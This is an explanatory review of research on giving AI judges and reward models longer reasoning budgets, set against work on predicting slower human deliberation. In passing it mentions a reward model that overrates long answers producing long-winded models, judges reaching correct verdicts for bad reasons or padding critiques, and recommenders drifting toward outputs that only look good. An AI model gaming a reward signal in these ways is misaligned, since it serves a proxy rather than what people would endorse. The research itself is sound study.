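# Longer reasoning in AI judges and reward models, and what it can tell us about longer human deliberation

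## What is a judge's reasoning budget, and why compare it with human thinking time?

A judge is a language model that scores an answer or picks the best of several. The answers usually come from another language model, though a judge can also grade its own output or a student's homework. Developers can let a judge reason for longer and measure whether its verdicts improve. People also often reach a different verdict after ten days than after ten seconds, but it is rarely practical to collect ten-day verdicts in large numbers. Researchers therefore have a practical reason to ask whether a judge's behavior with more computation helps predict a person's behavior with more time.

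### Judges and reward models

A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train another model or to select among its outputs. Developers need one because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences between pairs of answers, and fit a reward model to those preferences. Then they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A simpler use is best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers to the same question and the user gets the one with the highest score.

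Either way, errors in the scores affect the answers. If a reward model scores long answers slightly too high, training on its scores will produce a long-winded model. For this reason, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) argue in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that reward design is central to training and shapes both what a model learns and how it generalizes.

A model can be both a judge and a reward model, because "judge" describes what it does and "reward model" describes what its scores are used for.

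A scalar reward model outputs a number directly, with no written reasoning. Developers usually build one by adding a small extra layer to a language model, which converts the model's internal state at the end of an answer into a single score. To train it they use a formula that turns the scores of two answers, *r*(A) and *r*(B), into a probability that a human would prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

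Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to about 73%, and a lead of three points to about 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula gives high probability to the choices that human raters made. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. A scalar reward model reads the answer once and outputs its score, so it has no stage at which it could think for longer.

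A generative reward model writes an assessment in ordinary text, and a program then reads the score off that text. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) names the language-model judge as the commonest type. In a typical prompt, which Lambert reprints, the developer tells the model to compare two answers, explain the comparison briefly, and finish with a mark for the first answer, the second, or a tie. That explanation could just as well run to thirty pages, which is why the experiments on longer judging concern generative models. (There are hybrids that write a critique and then output a number through an added layer. Developers can lengthen the critique in those as well.)

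Judges also differ in how many answers they see at once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes sample prompts for the two common formats, scoring a single answer from 1 to 10 and choosing between two answers. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), comparison is central to collecting preferences, while single scores suit work that needs an absolute standard, such as grading against a rubric. A comparison doesn't show whether the winning answer is good, since both may be wrong.

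Comparison also takes more computation. Scoring eight answers one at a time takes eight verdicts, while comparing every pair takes 28. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) tests a method in which the judge compares each answer with one reference answer, picked at random from the same batch. For eight answers, that would take seven comparisons.

### The budget

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. The model runs once for each token it produces, so the number of tokens is a rough measure of the computation it has used. Each token also becomes part of the input for the next one, so a model can build on intermediate results it has written out.

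*Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2025) reproduces a well-known example in which a model must work out how many apples a cafeteria has after starting with 23, using 20 for lunch and buying 6 more. A model that answered at once gave 27. When the prompt included a similar problem with its steps worked out, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. Such written steps are usually called a chain of thought. The review reports that they help large models a lot on complex tasks and very little on simple ones. Newer models write much longer chains of thought without being prompted to.

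A judge's reasoning budget is the computation it may use before its verdict, counted in tokens of reasoning or in number of sampled verdicts. Developers can raise it in two ways:

- **Sequential scaling** spends the budget on one longer chain of reasoning. The judge may recheck a calculation, reread the question, or notice a flaw that it passed over before.
- **Parallel scaling** spends the budget on several independent verdicts and then combines them, most simply by majority vote.

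A longer chain of reasoning can bring in a consideration that the judge had missed, while a vote across repeated runs can only pick out the verdict the judge already tends to give. Voting also needs some randomness in the model's output. Lambert mentions that people who run judges often turn this randomness down to zero to get steadier ratings. A judge on that setting will give nearly the same verdict every time, so running it nine times adds little.

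### Two deliberation curves

A machine deliberation curve shows a judge's verdicts, or their accuracy, as a function of its reasoning budget. Majority voting is a simple example because its curve can be calculated by hand. Suppose a judge picks the better answer in one particular pair 70% of the time. A majority of three independent verdicts will be right 78% of the time, a majority of five 84%, and a majority of nine 90%. Accuracy approaches 100% as the number of votes grows.

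If the judge instead picks the better answer only 40% of the time, perhaps because the worse one is more fluent, a majority of three votes is right 35% of the time, five votes 32%, and nine votes 27%. Accuracy approaches zero as more votes are added. A curve's endpoint is the verdict it settles on as the budget grows, if it settles. Both curves have an endpoint, but the second curve's is wrong. A judge whose verdict has stopped changing may therefore be consistently wrong.

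A human deliberation curve shows a person's verdicts, or their accuracy, as a function of the time and resources spent. Owain Evans, in *Predicting Slow Judgment*, the slides for a 2017 workshop talk, writes *h*(*x*; *t*) for a person's guess about question *x* after time *t*, and *h*\*(*x*) for the same person's judgment after long deliberation and research, say five days. The example is a woman called Alice, who estimates the probability that various political statements are true. Evans made up the numbers to illustrate the problem:

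| Statement | 20 s | 60 s | 320 s | 540 s | About 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney cut the Massachusetts government | 50% | 40% | 20% | 25% | 0% |
| Rubio skipped 18 defense votes | 50% | 55% | 55% | 90% | 100% |
| The Keynesian response is right | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Obama will enforce Sharia law | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Someone who saw only the first nine minutes could make a decent guess at Alice's final estimates for Romney and Rubio. In the Keynesian row, however, her estimate stays at 50% through all four early readings and then moves, so those readings don't indicate which way it will go.

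Thinking time is also a less uniform measure for people than a reasoning budget is for judges. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) counts a judgment as fast if it takes roughly 30 seconds or less, while slow judgments may involve lengthy reasoning, research, experiments and discussion with other people. If we record only that Alice deliberated for five days, we can't tell whether she had a library or sat in an empty room, which would make her deliberation quite different.

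### Why not just pay people to think for longer?

The obstacle is cost. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference label costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while a label from an AI model costs less than a cent. A dollar pays for at most a few minutes of a person's thought.

Evans and colleagues give the example of a student looking for a video lecture. A lecture can seem useful at first glance but be full of errors that might take another student five hours of fact-checking to find. A million such evaluations would take five million hours, or about 2,500 years of full-time work for one person. A million 30-second impressions would take about four years.

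This gap is the basis of the argument for extrapolating from quick judgments to slow ones. Ought, a research organization that worked with Evans, describes the plan on its project page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*: collect many quick judgments and few slow ones, then train a model on both to predict the slow ones. (The 2018 study was a first attempt at this, with arithmetic estimates and political claims.) The plan relies on quick judgments containing some information about slow ones. Evans and colleagues think they generally do, and liken human thought to an "anytime" algorithm, which gives a usable answer whenever it is stopped and better answers the longer it runs. They allow for exceptions, such as a long calculation, where a person who is halfway through may have no idea what the result will be.

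Quick judgments agree with slow ones much of the time, but their differences matter more when a system optimizes strongly for the quick ones. Evans expects a system that optimizes for easily collected signals to do well at first and then drift away from what people would endorse on reflection. For example, a recommender that learns from clicks will find lectures that look good for 30 seconds, and as it gets better at finding them, it will also turn up more that only look good.

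### The idealized verdict

Five days is an arbitrary place to stop. Some questions need an hour, and others might need years, along with data that nobody has gathered. The idealized verdict is the one a person would reach with as much time, information and help as the question needs.

In AI research the idea owes a lot to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) built on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of describing a procedure for finding out what is good, instead of listing what is good, and giving a machine the goal of acting on the result. Christiano claimed only that his was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restriction. He did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI. His essay *Indirect decision theory*, on Arbital, defines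 the value of a possible world as how good he would judge it to be "after an idealized process of reflection".

Christiano later applied the same idea to single actions when he proposed approval-directed agents, and Evans takes up that proposal. Such an agent chooses the action that a person would rate most highly after slow judgment. But the person can't spend five days on every action, so in nearly all cases the agent has to predict a rating that nobody will ever give, by extrapolating along a human deliberation curve.

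It makes sense to aim at a person's considered verdict rather than at the truth when the verdict depends on preferences, as many of the verdicts that matter do. For example, whether a personal assistant handled a delicate email well depends partly on what its user cares about. Evans gives this dependence as a reason for predicting Alice's judgment even in a task about factual claims. For a checkable question, one whose right answer can be established independently of anyone's preferences, the truth is the better target where it is available, and a good enough process of reflection should arrive at it anyway.

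Taking the idea to its limit raises a serious difficulty. A few hours of thought will rarely change who somebody is, but a thousand years of solitary thought might, and could leave them with priorities their earlier self would find alien or alarming. It is then unclear why the later verdict should have authority over the earlier person. This seems to me less of a problem for modest extrapolations, say from a minute to a week.

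### What a machine curve would have to provide

Developers can observe far more of a judge's curve than of a person's. They can run the same judge on the same question with a hundred tokens of reasoning and again with a hundred thousand, and repeat this over thousands of questions. For people, they mostly have data on the first minute or so of thinking. If the two curves were related in some regular way, the judge's curve might help estimate the part of the human curve that is too expensive to measure.

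That hope depends on whether a judge's verdicts improve as its reasoning budget grows and, if so, whether the improvement is evidence about how a person's verdicts would change with more time.

If longer reasoning helps AI judges, it doesn't follow that longer deliberation helps people. A judge might improve on long proofs because a second pass catches dropped minus signs, while a person stuck on the same proof needs to look up a theorem they don't know. Conversely, a judge trained on a lot of careful human writing might reach the considered verdict almost at once, so longer reasoning would add little on the very questions where people change their minds after more thought.

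The two questions are easiest to separate when there is a right answer to check against. On a matter of taste or ethics, "improve" needs another standard, and the one available is usually a label that a person produced quickly. If a judge with a larger budget moved away from a rater's snap verdict and towards what the same rater would have said after a week of thought, it would be scored as less accurate against the snap verdict.

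## How is extra computation spent before a verdict?

Three papers from 2024 tried both sequential and parallel scaling on reward models, which until then had mostly been scalar. Their judges were small and are now dated, but later systems still use the same basic methods.

### Judges that write before they score

In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to judge whether solutions to math problems are correct. The model answers "Yes" or "No", and the probability it assigns to "Yes" is the solution's score. In a second version, the judge writes out a step-by-step check of the solution before answering.

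In one of their examples, a word problem, Tim replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix for $10, plus Hulu and Disney Plus at $10 each with 20% off for buying both. He saves $34. The solution to be graded missed the word "each", priced Hulu and Disney Plus at $8 together, and gave his saving as $42. A scalar model scored this solution 0.999 out of 1. The judge that wrote out its check priced the pair at $16 and scored the solution 0.0015.

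That second score is an average over *K* = 32 separately sampled checks:

score = (1/*K*) × [P(Yes | check 1) + P(Yes | check 2) + … + P(Yes | check *K*)]

This method, which Zhang and colleagues call majority voting, averages probabilities instead of counting votes, so a "Yes" with a low probability adds less than one with a high probability. When they used the judge to pick among another model's solutions to grade-school problems, the share of problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. Averaging even two checks worked better than using a single check written with the randomness turned off.

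A language model wrote the checks used for training. It was given a correct solution, and the researchers kept only the checks that reached the right verdict. When the model was not given the solution, many of the checks were poor even after this filtering, because a judge that guesses will be right half the time.

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar idea to preferences between answers, starting with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had no special training as a judge. The model agreed with the labels on general instructions 52% of the time, barely above chance, when it had to name the better answer at once. Agreement rose to 68% when it reasoned first and the researchers took the majority of 32 verdicts.

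They then trained the judge on its own reasoning. Training it to imitate only the assessments that reached the right verdict left accuracy at 67%. Training it to favor those assessments over ones that reached the wrong verdict raised accuracy to 74%, about the same as a scalar model's. The judge did better than the scalar models on RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 pairs of answers with known winners, which it had not seen in training. Taking the majority of 32 verdicts instead of a single verdict added 1.6 points on questions like those in training and 3.8 points on RewardBench.

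Mahan and colleagues also tried showing the judge the right verdict during training and asking it to write a justification. This worked on the familiar questions, but on RewardBench the trained judge did worse than the untrained one. They suspect the justifications were too unlike what the model would have written unaided.

The third design is the hybrid mentioned earlier, in which a model writes a critique and an added layer turns it into a number. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, found that the critique raised accuracy on RewardBench by 4.65 points for a small model and 5.84 for a large one. Sampling up to sixteen critiques of each answer and averaging the scores added much less, at most 0.70 and 0.49 points, and only on reasoning questions. Even on those questions, accuracy kept rising only for answers one or two sentences long, and for longer answers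 it fell after about eight critiques.

### Why a scalar model gains nothing from repeated sampling

A language model's text varies from run to run because the program draws each token at random, using probabilities the model computes. A scalar reward model draws no tokens and does the same arithmetic on the same input every time, so if it scores an answer 4.2 once, its average over 32 runs will also be 4.2.

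The hybrids have a milder form of the same problem. Their critiques vary, but the scores from the added layer vary much less. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, rebuilt Ankner's design on a 27-billion-parameter model and found that going from one sample to eight raised its overall accuracy from 68.5% to 68.8%. More samples help a judge only if its verdicts differ and the differences carry some information about which answer is better.

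### DeepSeek-GRM: principles, critiques and summed scores

In April 2025, Liu and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company DeepSeek, described a judge they had designed with this in mind. DeepSeek-GRM (for "generative reward model") has 27 billion parameters and handles general questions, including those with no fixed rule for what counts as a good answer. It reads the question and all the candidate answers, then writes its own principles, or criteria suited to that question. It critiques each answer against those principles and then gives each a whole-number score from 1 to 10, which a program extracts.

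A pilot experiment suggested that principles help when they are good. On a set of difficult chat questions, an ordinary 27-billion-parameter model picked the better answer 59.1% of the time with no principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with principles that GPT-4o had written and the researchers had filtered. GPT-4o got no benefit from its own unfiltered principles. The filter kept principles that had led to the right verdict, so some may have worked partly as hints to the answer.

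In the first of two training stages, an older DeepSeek model wrote three assessments of each question, and the researchers discarded those that reached a wrong verdict. They also dropped questions as too easy if all three assessments were right. For some questions, they told the model which answer was best before it wrote its assessment. These assessments sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning questions, which fits the trouble Mahan and colleagues had with justifications written after the fact.

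The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and training makes the successful kind more likely. The rule for success was short:

- +1 if the best answer gets a strictly higher score than every other answer
- −1 otherwise

Scores of 8 and 7 earn the same reward as scores of 10 and 1, and a tie counts as a failure. For a single answer, the score has to match its label. The reward isn't based directly on the principles, the critiques or their length, so the principles and critiques improve only to the extent that better ones lead to better scores.

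To spend a larger budget, Liu and colleagues run the judge *k* times, shuffle the order of the answers each time, and add up each answer's scores. Suppose that the judge scores two answers, A and B, four times:

| Sample | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Sum | 29 | 27 |

After one sample, the answers are tied and the choice between them is random. After four, A is ahead by two points. Ties also become rarer with more samples, because a single score can take only ten values, while a sum of four can take 37 and a sum of 32 can take 289.

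Summing takes account of margins, which a simple count of wins ignores. If B had scored 10 in the third sample, it would have won 30 to 29 despite scoring higher in only one of the four samples. Summing helps when a large margin means that one sample caught a serious error the others missed, but it hurts when that sample was just bad.

To reduce the effect of bad samples, Liu and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether a sample's principles and critiques had led to a correct verdict. This model, a scalar reward model that scores the judge's assessments, ranks the *k* samples, and the program adds up the scores from only the higher-ranked half.

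They tested the judge on four benchmarks, whose average is the overall score. Two of the four are halves of a collection called Preference Proxy Evaluations. One half records which answer people preferred, and the other has answers that are verifiably right or wrong, in subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. All the figures are percentages:

| Verdicts | Preference half | Correctness half | Overall |
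|---|---|---|---|
| 1, randomness off | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.9 |
| 1, sampled | 62.4 | 59.5 | 67.9 |
| 8, summed | 64.9 | 60.3 | 70.6 |
| 32, summed | 65.3 | 60.4 | 71.0 |
| 8, filtered and summed | 66.4 | 63.0 | 72.0 |
| 32, filtered and summed | 67.2 | 63.2 | 72.8 |

Sampling 32 verdicts instead of one adds 3.1 points overall, and most of that gain comes from the first eight. The gain is larger on preference (2.9 points) than on correctness (0.9), so extra computation might help more with preference.

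The first row of the table is evidence against that reading. Sampling needs randomness, which lowers a single verdict's score by 2.3 points on the preference half and 0.3 on the correctness half. Much of the gain from extra verdicts only makes up for this loss. Compared with one verdict with the randomness off, 32 summed verdicts add 0.6 points on each half and 1.1 overall. An ordinary judge that picks a winner from each pair, with the same base model and nearly the same training, did worse still, scoring 67.8% overall with the randomness off and 67.6% with a majority of eight sampled verdicts.

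Filtering adds more than this, and it helps most on correctness. With 32 samples, it raises accuracy on the correctness half from 60.4% to 63.2% and on the preference half from 65.3% to 67.2%. When Liu and colleagues kept only the top-ranked sample of the 32, accuracy on the correctness half rose further, to 65.2%, but accuracy on RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, fell from 69.7% to 65.2%. The filter relies on a second model trained on labeled verdicts, so its gains don't come purely from longer deliberation.

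A scalar model with the same base and much of the same training data scored 66.7% on the correctness half, higher than DeepSeek-GRM scored with any budget in the table. The scalar model also scored higher on the preference half, though it did far worse on RMB. When the researchers put the right answer in DeepSeek-GRM's prompt, its accuracy on the correctness half rose from 59.8% to 91.6%. DeepSeek-GRM could evidently compare an answer with a known solution, but it often couldn't find the solution itself, and more samples did little to change that.

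Liu and colleagues also compared sampling more verdicts with using a larger model. On RewardBench, the 27-billion-parameter judge scored 88.5% when they summed 32 of its verdicts, about the same as a 671-billion-parameter version scored with one. The comparison favors the smaller judge, because the larger one had completed only the first stage of training, on less data.

### The Reward Reasoning Model: one long comparison

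DeepSeek-GRM gets most of its extra computation from parallel scaling. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), published a month later, describes a family of judges built for both parallel and sequential scaling. Each judge reads a question and exactly two answers, writes a long chain of reasoning, and names a winner, with no ties allowed. The developers started from Qwen models that already wrote long chains of thought and trained them by reinforcement learning on about 420,000 pairs of answers. The reward was +1 for naming the right winner and −1 for naming the wrong one.

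Nothing in this reward asks for longer reasoning, but it can lengthen reasoning indirectly. The training method, group relative policy optimization, has the judge assess the same pair several times (sixteen, in this case) and compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose that four of the sixteen assessments pick the right answer. The average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so each successful assessment has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failed one about −0.6. Training then makes the successful assessments more likely and the failed ones less likely. If rechecking a calculation was more common in the successful assessments, it becomes more common overall and the chains grow. If all sixteen succeed, every advantage is zero, and training on that pair favours neither longer nor shorter reasoning.

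We would therefore expect reasoning to get longer where it changes verdicts and to stay about the same length elsewhere. Liu and colleagues found roughly this pattern in DeepSeek-GRM, which was trained with nearly the same reward. After reinforcement learning, its assessments were much longer on reasoning questions, about the same length on chat, and slightly shorter on safety.

*Reward Reasoning Model* gives no comparable figures for length, but it does report how often certain words and phrases appear. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 53% of assessments by the starting model and 63% of those by the 32-billion-parameter judge trained from it. The share with words that signal a change of approach, such as "alternatively", rose from 34% to 41%. These counts are weak evidence of better thinking, since a model can write "wait" and then repeat itself.

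A judge rewarded for correct verdicts can also reach them for bad reasons. *EnGRICH* (2026), which trains judges with critiques written by people, measures this by comparing a judge's critique with a person's feedback on the same two answers. A language model turns the person's feedback into a checklist of three to seven points and matches the claims in the judge's critique to those points. The critique scores 2*M*/(*a* + *h*), where *M* is the total strength of the matches, *a* is the number of claims and *h* is the number of points on the checklist. A critique with six claims, three of which fully match points on a four-point checklist, scores 0.6. If the judge pads it out to twelve claims with no new matches, the score falls to about 0.38. Adding claims raises the score only if they match points the person also made.

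The best evidence that the reasoning itself matters comes from a control experiment. "Reward Reasoning Model" compares its judges with a second set, trained from the same base models on the same data, that named the winner immediately. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the 32-billion-parameter judge that reasoned scored 98.3%, against 90.9% for the one that didn't. On the benchmark's harder chat questions it did worse, scoring 81.1% against 85.1%. Over the whole benchmark it led by less than a point, 91.2% to 90.4%.

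#### More than two answers

*Reward Reasoning Model* uses two methods to compare larger groups of answers with a judge that reads only two at a time. In a knockout tournament, the program pairs the answers at random, and the winner of each match goes through to the next round. Finding a winner among *n* answers takes *n* − 1 matches. In a round robin, every answer meets every other, which takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 matches, and the program converts the results into an Elo rating for each answer, as in chess. These ratings make the round robin more useful for training, and developers can save computation by playing only some of the matches.

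Either format leaves room for voting, because the judge can decide each match several times and the majority verdict counts. The developers tried all four combinations on a set of competition mathematics problems, with eight candidate solutions to each:

| Format | Verdicts per problem | 7B judge | 32B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout, one verdict per match | 7 | 88.2% | 90.0% |
| Round robin, one verdict per match | 28 | 88.5% | 90.3% |
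| Knockout, eight verdicts per match | 56 | 88.7% | 90.4% |
| Round robin, eight verdicts per match | 224 | 88.8% | 90.5% |

Accuracy rises with every increase in the number of verdicts, but using 32 times as many adds only about half a percentage point. There wasn't much room for improvement, since choosing the most common final answer without a judge already gave 86.8%, and a perfect judge would have reached 91.7%. On the remaining problems, all eight solutions were wrong.

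Voting raised accuracy more where there was more room for improvement. On questions from three knowledge and mathematics benchmarks, with 32 candidate answers per question, taking five verdicts per match instead of one raised the larger judge's accuracy from 77.4% to 79.7%. The smaller judge's accuracy rose from 66.8% to 68.2%, though it fell from 49.2% to 49.0% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On RewardBench, sixteen votes raised the smaller judge's accuracy from 82.2% to 84.8% and the larger judge's from 91.2% to 91.9%.

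For sequential scaling, the developers cut the judge off when it reached a set limit of reasoning tokens. They then allowed it 100 more tokens to state its verdict, because none of the verdicts they had examined needed more and a larger allowance would have let the judge keep reasoning. Accuracy on RewardBench rose with the limit for judges of all three sizes (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters).

### How experimenters set the budget

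An experimenter can easily control the number of verdicts by running the judge more times. The length of a chain of reasoning is harder to control, because a model normally stops when it produces a marker that ends its reasoning. Different ways of changing that length are different experiments.

The least forceful way to get a model to reason longer is to ask it to. Some commercial models have settings for low, medium and high effort, and some respond to phrases such as "think harder" in the prompt. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), a study of cases where longer reasoning makes models worse, combined such phrases with a stated token budget. The requested budget correlated only modestly with the length of the reasoning, so the study plotted accuracy against the average length the models actually produced. A curve plotted against the requested budget may cover a much narrower range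 of reasoning lengths than its labels suggest.

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced two more forceful techniques, together called budget forcing. To shorten the reasoning, the program inserts the end marker once the model reaches a limit, and the model has to answer from the reasoning it has done so far. To lengthen it, the program replaces the model's end marker with the word "Wait", after which the model usually continues reasoning. With forced continuation, the paper's 32-billion-parameter model went from 50% to 57% on a set of competition mathematics problems.

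Forced continuation has two versions, and *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) uses both. In one, the program adds "Wait" a fixed number of times, so the final length varies by question. In the other, it keeps adding "Wait" until the reasoning reaches an exact number of tokens. The second version gives every question the same budget. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, a question the model could settle in 500 gets most of its tokens after the model would have stopped.

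When a program caps a model's reasoning or forces it to continue, the combined results can look like a single curve in which accuracy rises with reasoning length. *It's Not That Simple* (2025) argues that the two parts of the curve have different causes. In its experiments, most of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning came from the caps, which lowered accuracy by interrupting the models. Adding "Wait" to force more reasoning sometimes raised accuracy, sometimes lowered it and sometimes left it unchanged. Models that learn to reason at length through reinforcement learning differ from both cases because they develop the skill to use longer reasoning as they learn to produce it.

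The sequential result for the Reward Reasoning Model comes from capping the reasoning of judges that had learned to reason with room for about 8,000 tokens. Performance rises as the cap is raised, which shows that the judges need much of the reasoning they normally do. The result doesn't show whether they would judge better if they kept reasoning past the point where they normally stop, which is the more relevant question for much longer deliberation.

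The human equivalents would be telling a student in an exam to take their time, collecting their paper after ten minutes, and refusing to accept it when they try to hand it in. These would probably affect the student's answers in different ways.

Experimenters can also use natural variation in chain length instead of setting the length themselves. Comparing long and short chains across different questions would be misleading, because models write more on questions they find hard and also get more of those wrong. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* avoids this by sampling five responses to each question, ranking them from shortest to longest, and comparing accuracy at each rank, so that every rank contains the same questions. Even then, the error may have caused the extra length, if the model made a mistake early on and wrote the rest of the chain trying to recover.

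## Do judges keep improving on questions with a checkable answer?

Judges keep improving on some tasks as they reason for longer, at least for the amounts of reasoning that researchers have tried. The gains are clearest in mathematics, when the judge has to find a mistake in a long solution. On other tasks the gains are smaller, and sometimes a judge that reasons for longer does worse.

### Finding the first wrong step

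ProcessBench is a benchmark of 3,400 language-model solutions to mathematics problems, ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. Human annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution, or marked the solution as correct. The judge has to do the same without seeing the right answer. Its F1 score, out of 100, falls when the judge misses an error, picks the wrong step, or reports an error in a correct solution.

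*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) compares four ways of running a judge on this task:

- **One pass.** The judge reads the whole solution, writes one chain of reasoning, and names the first wrong step.
- **Voting.** The judge does this eight times and the majority decides.
- **Step by step.** The program asks about each step separately. To judge step 3, the model reads the problem and steps 1 to 3, writes a new chain of reasoning about step 3 alone, and marks it correct or incorrect. The earliest step it marks incorrect becomes its answer.
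- **Both.** The judge examines each step several times and takes a vote on each one.

The solutions average 7.56 steps, so judging step by step takes about as much compute as a vote among eight chains. Doing both, with eight chains for each step, would take about 60 chains per solution.

The researchers used reasoning models with no special training as judges. These are the average F1 scores over four sets of problems:

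| Judge | One pass | Voting | Step by step | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.9 | 71.5 | 75.3 | 82.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

All four judges improved with voting, improved more when they judged step by step, and did best with both. QwQ-32B rose from 74.5 to 82.0, compared with 78.3 for a 72-billion-parameter scalar model trained specifically to score steps.

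The three 32-billion-parameter judges started as much as 25 points apart and finished within a point of one another. The extra computation made up for a low starting score, but none of the three finished far above 82. The 7-billion-parameter judge gained 19 points but still finished below where two of the larger ones started.

The researchers describe the improvement as monotonic, meaning that performance kept rising as the judges produced more reasoning. Average scores did rise across these four methods, but scores did not rise steadily on every set of problems. On the grade-school problems, the R1-Distill 32B judge scored 83.9 with one pass, 82.2 with voting, 80.3 with step-by-step judging, and 86.6 with voting and step-by-step judging combined.

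False alarms may explain the dip. Suppose that a judge wrongly rejects 3% of correct steps. A correct eight-step solution then has only a 78% chance of passing all eight checks (0.97⁸). On easy problems, where one pass already finds most of the real errors, the false alarms from separate checks can outweigh the extra errors they catch. Voting on each step would remove many of the chance rejections, which fits the high score for combining voting with separate checks. In a related test, step-by-step judges rejected more correct solutions than judges that assessed the whole solution at once, but the solutions they passed were more likely to be right.

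Better verdicts also led to better answers. Three models generated 64 answers to each problem from seven benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science. Scalar models picked the best of all 64, while the reasoning judges picked from only eight, which kept the total computation comparable. The reasoning judges still did better, by 4.3% to 6.6%. Their advantage was especially clear on programming problems, where the scalar models made worse picks as the number of answers grew.

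These experiments cover only subjects with answers that are easy to verify, and none includes a leading commercial model. They also don't vary length alone, because a judge that works step by step produces more reasoning but also answers a narrower question at each step.

### When a verdict takes work

The simplest experiment on longer reasoning is to run the same judge with its reasoning switched off and then on. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, did this with three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, showing every pair of answers in both orders. The results for the largest, with 4 billion parameters, were:

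| Questions | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Computation, relative to off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 1.5× |
| Hard chat | 60.1% | 78.8% | 1.9× |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 1.5× |
| Reasoning | 77.1% | 96.1% | 2.5× |

On average, reasoning added 10.5 points for 1.8 times the computation. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt instead added 4.5 points for about eight times the computation. Combining several verdicts that the judge gave without reasoning added less than a point for three times the computation.

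The exception was safety, where a written rubric raised accuracy to 95.3%, well above what reasoning achieved, with only a quarter more computation. Jayarao and colleagues say this is because safety verdicts depend on policy. The rubric defined proper and excessive refusals, and a judge can't work out someone else's policy by reasoning alone.

These models had no training as judges, so the test may overstate the benefit of reasoning by comparing it with a weak alternative. In the Reward Reasoning Model's control experiment, where both versions of the judge were trained, reasoning added only about 7 points on the same benchmark's reasoning questions.

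*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on three benchmarks, using Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Reasoning brought the largest gains relative to its cost in mathematics and programming. On safety and knowledge questions, it added little and sometimes lowered accuracy.

To find out why, they looked at individual cases. Reasoning helped when the judge had to check intermediate steps or weigh several requirements. It made little difference when the better answer was obvious, as it often was for short factual questions. It sometimes did harm because the judge broadened the question to include irrelevant considerations.

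Reasoning can only change accuracy where it changes the verdict, so the gain comes down to a subtraction:

gain = share of verdicts that reasoning corrects − share that it spoils

If reasoning corrects 8% of a judge's verdicts and spoils 7%, accuracy rises by only one percentage point, even though 15% of the verdicts have changed. A small average gain can therefore hide large effects in both directions. If developers could predict which questions reasoning helps with, they could have the judge reason only on those. Zhang and colleagues trained a small program, called a router, to make that choice. They designed it to make the verdicts as accurate as possible while keeping average computation under a fixed limit. They also designed it to handle a different mix of questions from the one in its training data, because a router trained mostly on mathematics might misjudge both the benefit of reasoning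 and the computation required on other subjects.

Even mathematics doesn't always take much work to judge. In *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), the judge sees the reference answer next to the student's solution, so marking a mathematics problem mostly means checking whether two results match. The researchers tested 16 judges with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. Thirteen could run under both a ten-token limit, enough for a one-word verdict, and an 8,192-token limit.

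On mathematics, the ten-token verdicts were more accurate than the long ones for eight of the thirteen judges, but the long verdicts were more accurate for eight of the thirteen on general reasoning, which included questions about common sense and popular misconceptions. The largest differences were on questions that can't be settled by matching. On a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 71.4% to 94.6% when it could reason.

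Across all the subjects together, longer reasoning mostly helped the weaker judges:

| Judge | Ten tokens | Up to 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.5% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.6% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.5% | 87.9% |
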